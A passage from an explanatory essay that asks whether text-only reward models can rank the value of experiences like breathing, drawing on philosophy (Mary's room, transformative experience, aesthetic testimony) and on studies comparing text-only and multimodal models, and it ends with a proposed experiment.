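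A further result suggests that the models stored the good or bad quality as a fact about the place rather than as a memory of their own feelings. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a woman called Maya visited the zones, and added the good or bad pattern while the model processed her visits. In all three models they tested this way, Maya's visits influenced the model's choice about as much as its own visits had.

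## Whether the worth of an experience can be learned from reports

Language models can evidently learn from text which things people consider good. Some philosophers would reply that this is not the same as knowing what a thing is worth, because nobody can learn how good or bad an experience is from a report alone. Their objection applies even to a learner who understands every word of the report, so it doesn't depend on the octopus argument about meaning.

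The value of breathing is hard to learn from reports. People seldom write about it, and they may value it because they have felt what it is like to lack air.

### Mary and the value of seeing red

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and television, but she has never seen a colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains, Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, since Mary already knew all the physical ones. He later changed his mind, writing in *Postscript on Qualia* that somebody could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical facts about our world.

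In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) asks instead whether Mary can know, before she leaves the room, how good it will be to see red. Paul thinks she can't. Red might delight or frighten Mary, and even if she knew it would frighten her, she wouldn't know how much. Paul allows that someone who knew all of a completed science might work out which feelings red would cause, but sets this possibility aside because no real person knows that much. The limit Paul describes may therefore come from how much a learner knows rather than from the nature of value.

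To apply the argument to breathing, suppose that Mary has lived among colours but has never been short of breath. She has never choked, dived into a pool or run for a bus. She knows from textbooks that carbon dioxide builds up in the blood of a person who stops breathing, that the build-up causes an urge to inhale, and that the person dies within minutes. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Mary has never felt the lack of air, or anything much like it.
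2. Nobody can know what an experience is like without having had it, or one much like it.
3. Nobody can judge how good or bad an experience is without knowing what it is like.
4. Therefore, Mary can't judge how bad it is to lack air.

To reach a conclusion about the worth of breathing, the argument also needs the premise that people value breathing because of how bad it feels to go without. Paul's argument concerns subjective value, the value of what an experience is like for the person who has it. But the feeling is only part of the reason people value breathing, because going without air also kills. Mary knows this, and it alone justifies ranking breathing above almost anything else people enjoy, since they must be alive to enjoy anything. The argument has even less to do with gravity and the universe, which people don't value mainly for what it is like to experience them.

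### Information and abilities

David Lewis agreed that no lesson could teach a person what Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, tastes like. But his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) argues that people who taste it gain abilities, not information. They can then recognise the taste, imagine it, and use their imagination to predict what they would do, such as whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. The abstract of *What Experience Teaches* (1988) adds the ability to remember the experience.

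Lewis illustrated his view with a machine that has two parts, like a clock radio. One part is a "smart data bank", which stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of each pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. Lewis saw no reason to expect that the machine could also make a template from a stored description. If it had a full description of a pattern but no template, it would lack an ability without lacking information, or at most it would lack the information in a usable form. He suggested that people might be rather like this machine.

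If Lewis is right, Mary's textbooks need not leave out any fact about suffocation, including any fact about how bad it is. That helps the case for learning value from text. But Mary still lacks an ability that people rely on to decide what they want. To choose between two minutes without air and a day without food, most people would imagine both. Mary can't imagine the first, so she has to find out what other people chose.

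A data bank could never taste Vegemite ice cream, but it could predict who would want a second helping if somebody had stored enough records of who took one. Without such records, it might have all the relevant information about yeast and ice cream and still be unable to use it to make that prediction. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini rated words for touch poorly until Wu and colleagues trained it on some human ratings.

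### Ranking sunsets from inside the room

Suppose the original Mary's library contains a million people's ratings of sunsets, along with measurements of the light. She could learn that people rate deep reds above pale greys, and rank tonight's sunset from measurements of its light alone. She might predict a stranger's rating as well as someone watching from the beach, without knowing what it is like to see red.

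In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reject the premise that nobody can judge how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. They point out that the feel of an experience is different from its value, since Mary may prefer the taste of sugar while her prison guard prefers the taste of salt. Somebody could therefore know how good an experience is without knowing how it feels, or the reverse.

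The main example is a free fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience so rare that almost none of them will have had it before. Thousands have tried it, and all say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but these reports give her excellent reason to think she would value it too. People can also learn from reports that an experience is bad. Most people have never been tortured, yet they rightly refuse to undergo torture for a couple of dollars, partly because of what survivors have said about it.

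Suffocation is more like torture than like seeing red, because everyone who reports on it says it is terrible. The Mary who has never been short of breath can be confident that they are right, just as the speed daters in Gilbert's experiment could predict their own enjoyment from a stranger's rating.

Dougherty and colleagues describe two other ways of judging an unfamiliar experience. One is to watch behaviour. A dog racing along a beach with its tail wagging is obviously happy, although nobody knows what it is like to be a dog. The other is to compare the experience with similar ones. Someone revolted by soy sauce and anchovies has reason to expect to dislike Vegemite, which is also intensely salty. A text-only model can learn about behaviour from descriptions, such as accounts of drowning swimmers who climb on top of their rescuers, but it has no experiences of its own to compare with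 suffocation.

*Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* (Cath, 2018) uses terms that make the loss clearer. Soldiers who have been to war have gold-standard knowledge of how war feels. An ambulance officer who has treated injured and violent people can gain silver-standard knowledge by learning from soldiers' accounts which parts of her work resemble war. A reader who learns truths about how war feels, without connecting them to any experience, has only bronze-standard knowledge.

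Cath doubts that people need gold-standard knowledge of an experience to estimate its value, partly because silver-standard knowledge may be enough. Anyone who has been winded by a fall, for example, has some silver-standard knowledge of drowning. This defence of ordinary people's judgment doesn't cover a text-only model, which has bronze-standard knowledge at best. The Mystery Closet example still applies to such a model, because Mary's confidence there doesn't depend on any resemblance to what she has felt before.

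### Mixed reports and missing ones

Paul's best-known example is having a first child. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like before having it, and personally transformative if it changes what that person cares about most. Parenthood is usually both. Prospective parents often imagine life with a child and ask whether they would like it. Paul argues that this isn't a rational way to decide for or against having a child, because they can't know the value of what they are trying to imagine.

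The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several objections. Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that parenthood would not be transformative for someone whose earlier experience was similar enough. Kind thinks that someone with a good enough imagination could work up gradually from an evening of babysitting to imagining parenthood. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice, and people can certainly expect to lose sleep and money.

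Arpaly blames poor imagination. Most people could work out that hot coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, but they have never thought about it. People also trust their imagination too much. A depressed person's family may dismiss what the person says because they think they can already imagine depression. A text-only learner has no memories of ordinary sadness to compare with the report, so in this respect its lack of experience might even help.

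Dougherty and colleagues add that if Paul's argument showed that nobody could put a value on new experiences, it would also show that hardly any decision is rational. Almost any decision could lead to some new experience. Accepting a first date, for instance, might eventually lead to parenthood.

Paul has two replies to the argument from testimony. The first is that people who rely on others' ratings aren't choosing based on what the experience would be like for them, so they aren't choosing authentically. Even if this is right, it doesn't apply to a reward model, which isn't deciding how to live. The second is that people value parenthood very differently. According to Dougherty and colleagues, Paul accepts that Mary could rely on the unanimous reports about the Mystery Closet, but sees a special problem where reports conflict.

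The durian, a pungent fruit, shows what conflicting reports can and can't provide. Suppose half of the people who try it quite like the taste and half find it nauseating. Mary should then think she has a 50% chance of liking it. If liking it would be worth 10 points to her and nausea would cost her 10, the expected value of trying it is

0.5 × 10 - 0.5 × 10 = 0

Paul would object that Mary can't know that the amounts are 10. She can learn the direction from words such as "delicious" and "disgusting", but in Paul's view she can learn the intensity only from experience. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* likewise says that people can't tell from reports such as "It smells like dead rats" how they will value the fruit.

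For a reward model, the conflict itself is less of a problem. If half of all raters would choose durian over nothing, the model should give the two options equal scores, which predicts a 50% chance that a randomly picked rater chooses durian. But that prediction may be wrong for a particular group, a problem the philosopher Sarah Moss discusses. Suppose that half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one can't assume she has a 50% chance of calling it miraculous. The same problem arises for a reward model if the people who wrote its training text differ from the people whose choices it has to predict.

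Reports about suffocation don't conflict, but it is hard to learn intensity from them. Writers call both traffic and drowning "terrible", so the word alone doesn't show how the two compare. Choices are better evidence, because people let surgeons cut a hole in their throat so that they can breathe but wouldn't do so to avoid a traffic jam. The gradations in the crowd's ranking on EloEverything also come from choices. Text can convey intensity when it records what people gave up for something.

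### Beauty and morals at second hand

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether anyone should call a thing beautiful on somebody else's word. Kant wrote in 1790 that if a man doesn't find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it can't compel him to agree inwardly. Richard Wollheim later gave the idea its standard form, the acquaintance principle, which says that judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects". On this view, someone who has never breathed the air on a mountain at dawn shouldn't call it glorious because a climber said it was.

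The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) divides philosophers who distrust aesthetic testimony, called pessimists, into two camps. One camp thinks testimony can't provide aesthetic knowledge at all. One of their arguments is that no rule lets us infer a thing's beauty from its ordinary features, so a person has to experience each beautiful thing to understand the claim that it is beautiful. Malcolm Budd answers that people who have seen some green things can understand "the door is green" even if they have never seen that shade. His answer works for people who have found other things beautiful, but not obviously for a learner who has never experienced beauty.

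Other pessimists accept that testimony can provide aesthetic knowledge, but think people shouldn't rely on it. Nguyen compares relying on it to taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon, because the point of looking at art is to work out a judgment, not merely to end up with a correct one. Lord and Ransom worry that people who defer to critics never develop taste because they don't practice judging for themselves.

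Optimists see no such barrier. Robson, in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, describes a tension between two influential claims about aesthetic judgment, one of which is that the test of time is the surest test of a work's value. A work passes that test by pleasing generation after generation, so anyone who trusts the test already treats other people's verdicts as evidence. *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, however, argues that a properly qualified version of the acquaintance principle survives the usual counterexamples, such as conceptual art, which people may be able to judge from a description.

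Both sides agree that testimony can't provide the experience of beauty or the appreciation that comes with it, but they disagree about whether it can justify beliefs about beauty. For predicting what people will find beautiful, the optimists have the better case, because verdicts from people with similar tastes are informative. The worry about marathons doesn't apply to a reward model, whose developers only want it to reach the right answer. But Aaron Meskin argues that people often give unreliable verdicts on art because they are snobbish or poorly informed. If reviewers praise what they think they ought to admire, a model trained on their reviews will overestimate how much people enjoy those works.

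Wollheim exempted moral judgments from his principle. Other philosophers do have doubts about moral testimony, but they don't usually demand first-hand experience. Hills and McGrath have argued that a moral judgment requires understanding the reasons behind it. Allan Gibbard, by contrast, holds that under the right conditions, another person's confidence in a norm counts in favour of accepting it.

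Suppose a father tells his daughter never to hold another child's head under water. If she obeys without knowing why, she protects other children in the pool as well as anyone could, but she might not realise that a pillow over the face is just as dangerous. If he explains that the other child couldn't breathe, she can work out the danger of the pillow herself, even if she has never been short of breath. Understanding matters for behaviour as well as for virtue, and people can pass on much of it in words.

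### Predicting, understanding and valuing

Some understanding may still require experience. In *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Mørch imagines a woman named Mary who knows all the science of pain but has never felt any. When she burns her hand, she learns what pain feels like, and she also seems to learn that people try to avoid it because it feels that way. According to Mørch, nobody who has felt pain needs to ask why that feeling would make people avoid it, whereas a physical explanation always leaves open why the laws of physics hold.

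Mørch argues that experience also helps people predict behaviour. In Mørch's example, a woman called Maya has never felt pain or learned that people avoid it. When she steps on a nail, she can immediately predict that she and everyone else will try to avoid that feeling unless they have some reason not to. Without the experience, she would have had to observe many cases and generalise from them. Mørch discusses apparent exceptions, such as patients with pain asymbolia, who report pain but have no inclination to avoid it. Mørch also describes a related argument from Kahane's *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2010), that somebody who feels pain for the first time learns why it is bad and why people shouldn't inflict it on others.

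These arguments concern predicting what people will choose, understanding why they choose it, and valuing it, which means caring about it oneself. Any of these can occur without the others. A newborn values air enough to fight for it without predicting or understanding anything, and the Mary who has never been short of breath can predict that a drowning man will grab at anything that floats.

| Achievement | In the case of breathing | Obstacle for a learner without experience | Does a reward model need it? |
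|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Knowing that people will give up almost anything for air | Few people write about ordinary breathing | Yes |
| Understanding | Grasping why they will | Text explains the danger of suffocation better than the feeling | Only where it improves predictions |
| Valuing | Wanting air oneself | The learner has nothing at stake | No |

Paul's argument and the acquaintance principle mostly concern what a person can know or appreciate from their own point of view, so neither shows that a reward model can't predict people's choices. Mary could rank breathing correctly from other people's choices without knowing how suffocation feels, so if reward models ranked breathing too low, not knowing that feeling would not be enough to explain the error. The training text must also have contained too little evidence of those choices, or the model must have failed to use it.

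Christian and colleagues compared rankings, and a model can produce a perfect ranking without caring about anything on the list. Somebody might still object that a system that stands in for human values should hold them, not just predict them. That would be reasonable to demand of a friend or a judge, who has to decide what to do when nobody is checking, but it isn't needed for ranking.

Mørch's example supports a more modest version of the text-only explanation, which is easier to defend. Maya needed only one experience with a nail to predict what everyone would do, while a learner without such experience needs many recorded cases. When there are few records, people can also use what they have felt, which a text-only model can't do. The difference between people and text-only models should therefore be largest in situations that nobody has written about.

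Suppose an inventor proposes a machine that keeps a patient's blood full of oxygen but lets carbon dioxide build up to a level that is harmless but makes the patient feel short of breath all day. A learner who had learned only that people value breathing because it keeps them alive might recommend the machine. Anyone who has been badly out of breath would object at once. A text-only model could object too, but it would have to connect what textbooks say about carbon dioxide with what patients say about breathlessness. Researchers could test a reward model by comparing its scores for an answer that recommends the machine and one that warns against it.

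## What changes when models also learn from images or bodily signals

If reward models misjudge things because they lack experience, a model with richer input should rank things more like people do. Nobody appears to have tested this on the crowd's list with a multimodal reward model, one that learned from images or other inputs as well as text. The available evidence is indirect and comes from comparisons of how models group objects, reward models that score answers about pictures, and an experiment that turned drivers' pulses into a reward.

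### What the ten models learned from

The ten models in the ranking study learned from text alone. Four of them are based on Google's Gemma 2 family. *Gemma 2* (2024) states that these models are not multimodal and that Google trained the largest on 13 trillion tokens from web pages, code and scientific articles. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes similar text data for Meta's models, and NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 3b* lists text as the input and output of the smallest Llama model in the study.

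Some information from images may have reached the models anyway. Meta kept the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures because they often contain mathematical formulas. Google trained the smallest Gemma to match a larger model's next-token probabilities, so it could have indirectly picked up whatever that model had learned.

Google has since added image understanding to its Gemma family with the models described in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, describes the Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 as natively multimodal. Many other leading models also learn from images, so a weakness caused by learning from text alone might not appear in reward models built today.

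### Which objects go together

The largest comparison of the two kinds of model tested their judgments of similarity. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the task of picking the odd one out of three objects, as in the test of Llama 3's concepts. People had already made 4.7 million such choices while looking at photographs of 1,854 objects. The researchers gave the same sets of three to GPT-3.5 as written names and descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision as photographs.

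For people and for each model, a program scored every object on 66 dimensions, adjusting the scores until objects the chooser had treated as alike had similar ones. Most of the dimensions were easy to name, such as "food-related" or "electronics". Du and colleagues found that 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human one at more than 0.4. Both models lacked the human dimensions for red, white and black, but Gemini had some for shape and crowdedness.

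The multimodal model was therefore closer to people, as the text-only explanation would predict. But the two models came from different companies and differed in much more than access to images. Gemini also had the photograph while choosing, whereas GPT-3.5 had a general description that left out how the particular object looked. Du and colleagues note that describing each picture, including its colour and texture, would bring a text-only model closer to people.

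The advantage of learning from images disappears on some other measures. When a program used the dimensions to sort 1,112 objects into 18 categories, it was right 83.4% of the time with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with people's. In a smaller test with 48 objects, the choices of Qwen2-VL, which takes images, matched human similarities better than those of the text-only Llama 3.1 (correlations of 0.70 and 0.51). But when the team compared the models' internal vectors instead of their choices, Llama matched better, with a correlation of 0.49 against 0.42 for Qwen2-VL.

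People's own judgments also depend less on pictures than one might expect. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgments from images converge with those from language, and that measures based on language models account for these judgments best.

Hardly any of this concerns value. One human dimension in Du and colleagues' study, "disgusting", does involve a judgment of good and bad, but in Gemini it had merged with a dimension for animals into one for insects. A model can evidently learn from photographs to group cockroaches with beetles without grouping things by whether they disgust people.

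### Adding pictures to the same model

Comparing a model with a version of itself that also had visual training provides better evidence. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such pairs on text-only questions about written descriptions of scenes. If a description mentioned a dog on a sofa, for example, the question might ask about the animal on the sofa, so the model had to use the fact that dogs are animals. To get credit, the model also had to correctly answer four versions of the question that named the wrong kind of thing.

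In six of the seven pairs, the model with visual training did better. Qin and colleagues then asked the models directly about 276 pairs of categories, such as whether a cat is an animal or whether a cat is a vehicle. On these questions, most of the visually trained models did about as well as their text-only partners. Partners also arranged categories internally in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. Qin and colleagues conclude that visual training helped the models use the category information they already had but added little to it.

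This result fits the version of the text-only explanation in which a reward model has learned the facts about breathing, but they have little effect on its scores. Visual training could then improve the score for "breathing" without adding any new facts. But visual training usually includes captions and questions as well as images, so Qin and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the extra text.

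*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) describes a tighter test on a small scale. A small language model started with vectors derived from images for some words, then trained on text alone, with a limit of 10 million words. The influence of the images lasted to the end of training, and the model did better on a test of objects' properties. But Llama 3 learned from more than a million times as much text. Images may help most when a model has little text to learn from, since a model that has processed thousands of descriptions of strawberries would learn less from a photograph of one.

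### The claim that text and images lead to the same place

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed in their Platonic Representation Hypothesis that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their internal representations converge on a shared model of the world, whether the data are text, images or sounds. If they are right, a lack of images can't explain the difference between a large text-only model and people.

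Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, explain the main test. It uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with a caption. A vision model converts the pictures into vectors, and a language model does the same for the captions. For each picture, the researchers list the k pictures with the closest vectors, and for its caption, the k captions with the closest vectors. The score is

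s = (number of items on both lists)/k

With k set to 10, a picture of a heron would score 0.3 if three of its ten neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. For one vision model and one language model, the average score over all pictures was 0.135, or 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would produce about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues found higher scores for more capable language models and took this as a sign of convergence.

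Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with a collection of 15 million images and captions, and average agreement between the text and image models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a picture of a car has few other vehicles nearby, so both models pick the same ones. In a large collection, the vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept agreeing as the collection grew, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop. Agreement between text and images also held steady when they let the lists of nearby items grow to 1% of the collection. The models seem to share broad categories but organise the items within them differently.

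Other researchers have questioned how to measure convergence. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for the similarity that large networks show by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this removed most of the trend towards greater overall similarity, but models still increasingly overlapped in which items they represented as neighbours. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on one common measure, untrained language models with random settings scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Some of the apparent similarity must therefore come from the networks' shared design.

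The strongest recent evidence for convergence comes from testing how models use their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately converted one model's directions into another's, even for words left out of the fitting. The researchers then rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to a vision-language model's representation of one region of an image. The vision-language model named a different object in that region, but its answers for the rest of the image did not change. The text-only model had therefore learned something about the object the word names in a form that a model with vision could use.

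*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that, as 58 models converged, those trained on other kinds of data moved towards the structure of language more than language models moved towards theirs. If this holds up, adding images might change how a language model represents the world less than the text-only explanation requires.

For the crowd's list, broad agreement may be enough, because breathing, electronics and pop groups are already very different from one another. But all these tests measure which things a model treats as similar, and similarity doesn't determine how much someone values a thing. For example, people who love liver and people who hate it would both group it with kidneys.

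### Scoring answers about pictures

Developers train multimodal reward models much as they train text-only ones. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text. Its standard training set contained about 200,000 preference pairs.

When a reward model learns from images as well as text, raters still judge answers, and the picture only helps the model check them. Suppose the picture shows a harbour and the user asks how many boats are in it. Raters will choose an answer with the correct number over one that mentions a lighthouse that isn't there, regardless of how they feel about harbours.

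Tests of multimodal reward models measure how well they pick the better answer. Multimodal RewardBench contains 5,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and questions about images. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) built one test from human rankings of eight models' answers about images, and another from 94,000 crowd judgments of answers about videos. A high score on any of these tests doesn't show that a reward model values forests more highly after processing photographs of them.

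Zhang and colleagues found that adding preference pairs without pictures improved their model's judgments of answers about pictures. Much of what a multimodal reward model learns from preference data may therefore be about what makes a good answer in general.

Reward models for generated pictures come closer to capturing what people value, because a rater may prefer one picture for its beauty. *Omni-Reward* (2025) covers generated pictures, video, sound and three-dimensional objects. But the rater's judgment also depends on the request. Someone who asks for a painting of a shipwreck wants it to be convincing, so the picture that deserves the highest score may show the worst disaster.

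Comparing a public multimodal reward model with the original ten would also be misleading. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a simple reward model trained on their standard data chose correctly in only 42.9% of pairs about safety and bias, where guessing would give 50%. A model with so little training in what to avoid might rank "Sex" much higher than the original ten did, which would bring it closer to the crowd for a reason unrelated to learning from pictures.

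### A reward from the pulse

Bodily signals are closer than images to what Christian and colleagues meant by embodied experience. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used such signals to teach a simulated car to drive.

McDuff and Kapoor asked four licensed drivers to steer through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes each, with a pulse sensor on one finger. When people are startled or anxious, their bodies divert blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, and the pulse wave in the finger shrinks. They trained a network to predict the size of the pulse from the driver's view. The network predicted smaller pulses close to walls and in tight turns, before any collision.

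The car then learned by trial and error, with the reward

R = λ × r + (1 - λ) × b

Here r is the reward for the task, such as speed, b is the predicted size of the pulse, from 0 (most stressed) to 1 (calmest), and λ sets how much weight each gets. Suppose taking a corner fast scores 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for calm, while taking it slowly scores 0.4 and 0.8. If λ is 1, only speed counts, so the fast corner scores higher. If λ is 0.25, the fast corner scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35 and the slow one scores 0.70.

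McDuff and Kapoor tested three tasks, which were going fast, travelling far and reaching a goal. In all three, the car learned faster and went longer before crashing with a suitable mixture of the task reward and the pulse reward than with the task reward alone. With the pulse reward alone, it stayed safe by barely moving. The pulse reward also worked better than a simple reward for keeping away from walls, so the network had probably learned about more than distance from walls. The main results relied on a network trained on one driver's data, though the other drivers' data gave similar results.

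The experiment supports the idea that bodies supply useful, early information about danger. But the car had no pulse of its own and learned from a record of other people's reactions, much as a language model learns from divers' memoirs. A pulse record differs from a memoir mainly in being continuous and involuntary, so it covers moments that nobody would bother to write about, such as ordinary breaths. McDuff and Kapoor didn't test whether written advice, such as "slow down before tight corners", would have helped as much.

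Pulse is also a poor general measure of value because it can reflect excitement as well as fear. A system rewarded only for calm might steer people away from roller coasters and first dates. Facial expressions distinguish pleasure from distress better. McDuff and Kapoor mention work by Jaques and colleagues, who used people's smiles to train a program that drew sketches. New viewers responded to the sketches with more positive expressions.

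McDuff and Kapoor propose extending their method to several internal drives, such as hunger, fear and pain. An agent of this kind could have a supply of something it needs and earn a reward for keeping the supply near a target. Let h be the current level, h' the level after an action and T the target. A simple reward would be

reward = |T - h| - |T - h'|

Suppose an agent is rewarded for raising its oxygen level toward a target of 100. A breath that raises the level from 98 to 100 earns a reward of 2, while one that raises it from 40 to 70 earns 30. Air would be worth little to the agent most of the time and a great deal when oxygen ran short, which resembles how people experience breathing. But this reward would teach the agent what air is worth to itself, so it would still have to learn about people to predict where they rank breathing among 7,530 things.

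### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with one text-only language model and create three versions of it:

1. The original model, with no further training.
2. A version trained further on captions and other text about pictures, without the pictures.
3. A version trained on the same text together with the pictures.

The second version is needed because visual training also adds text. Existing pairs of models are less suitable. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 differ in much more than image training. When Meta added vision to Llama 3, it left the language model's parameters unchanged, so a version made that way might respond to text-only questions much as the original did. But Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, the pair with the clearest difference in Qin and colleagues' study, would be adequate for a cheap first attempt.

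The researchers would turn all three versions into reward models using the same text-only preference data and the same settings. Christian and colleagues did this with different base models in 2026 and published their code. They also saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 training steps, which would matter here because an effect of the pictures might appear early and fade later, as the gap between Llama and Gemma partly did.

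Each reward model would then score the same 7,530 names as replies to the question from the original study, without pictures. In a second round, the third version could also receive the pictures that visitors to EloEverything saw. Comparing its scores across the two rounds would distinguish the effect of training on pictures from the effect of seeing them while scoring.

The main measure would be Kendall's tau between each version's ranking and the crowd's. Tau varied among the ten original models even without visual training, so the researchers would need to repeat the training several times with different random settings to learn how much it varies by chance. They should also choose groups of bodily, natural, emotional and technological items in advance, match them for crowd rank, and score each item under several names. Visual training can damage a model's handling of text, so they would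 have to check that all three versions still predicted raters' choices equally well.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Only the version with pictures moves towards the crowd | Pictures supply something that the captions lack |
| The versions with captions and with pictures move equally | More text about the visible world was enough |
| No version moves | Missing pictures do not explain the gap |

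If bodily items such as "breathing" moved more than "electronics", the first result would favour the text-only explanation. The third would count against that explanation only for sight, since photographs can't convey breathlessness. A fourth version could test bodily feeling by training on people's ratings of thousands of words for how strongly they feel them inside the body, with "breathing" and related words left out. If "breathing" then rose while equally popular items did not move, information about bodily feeling would have changed the ranking, even though the model received it as words and numbers.
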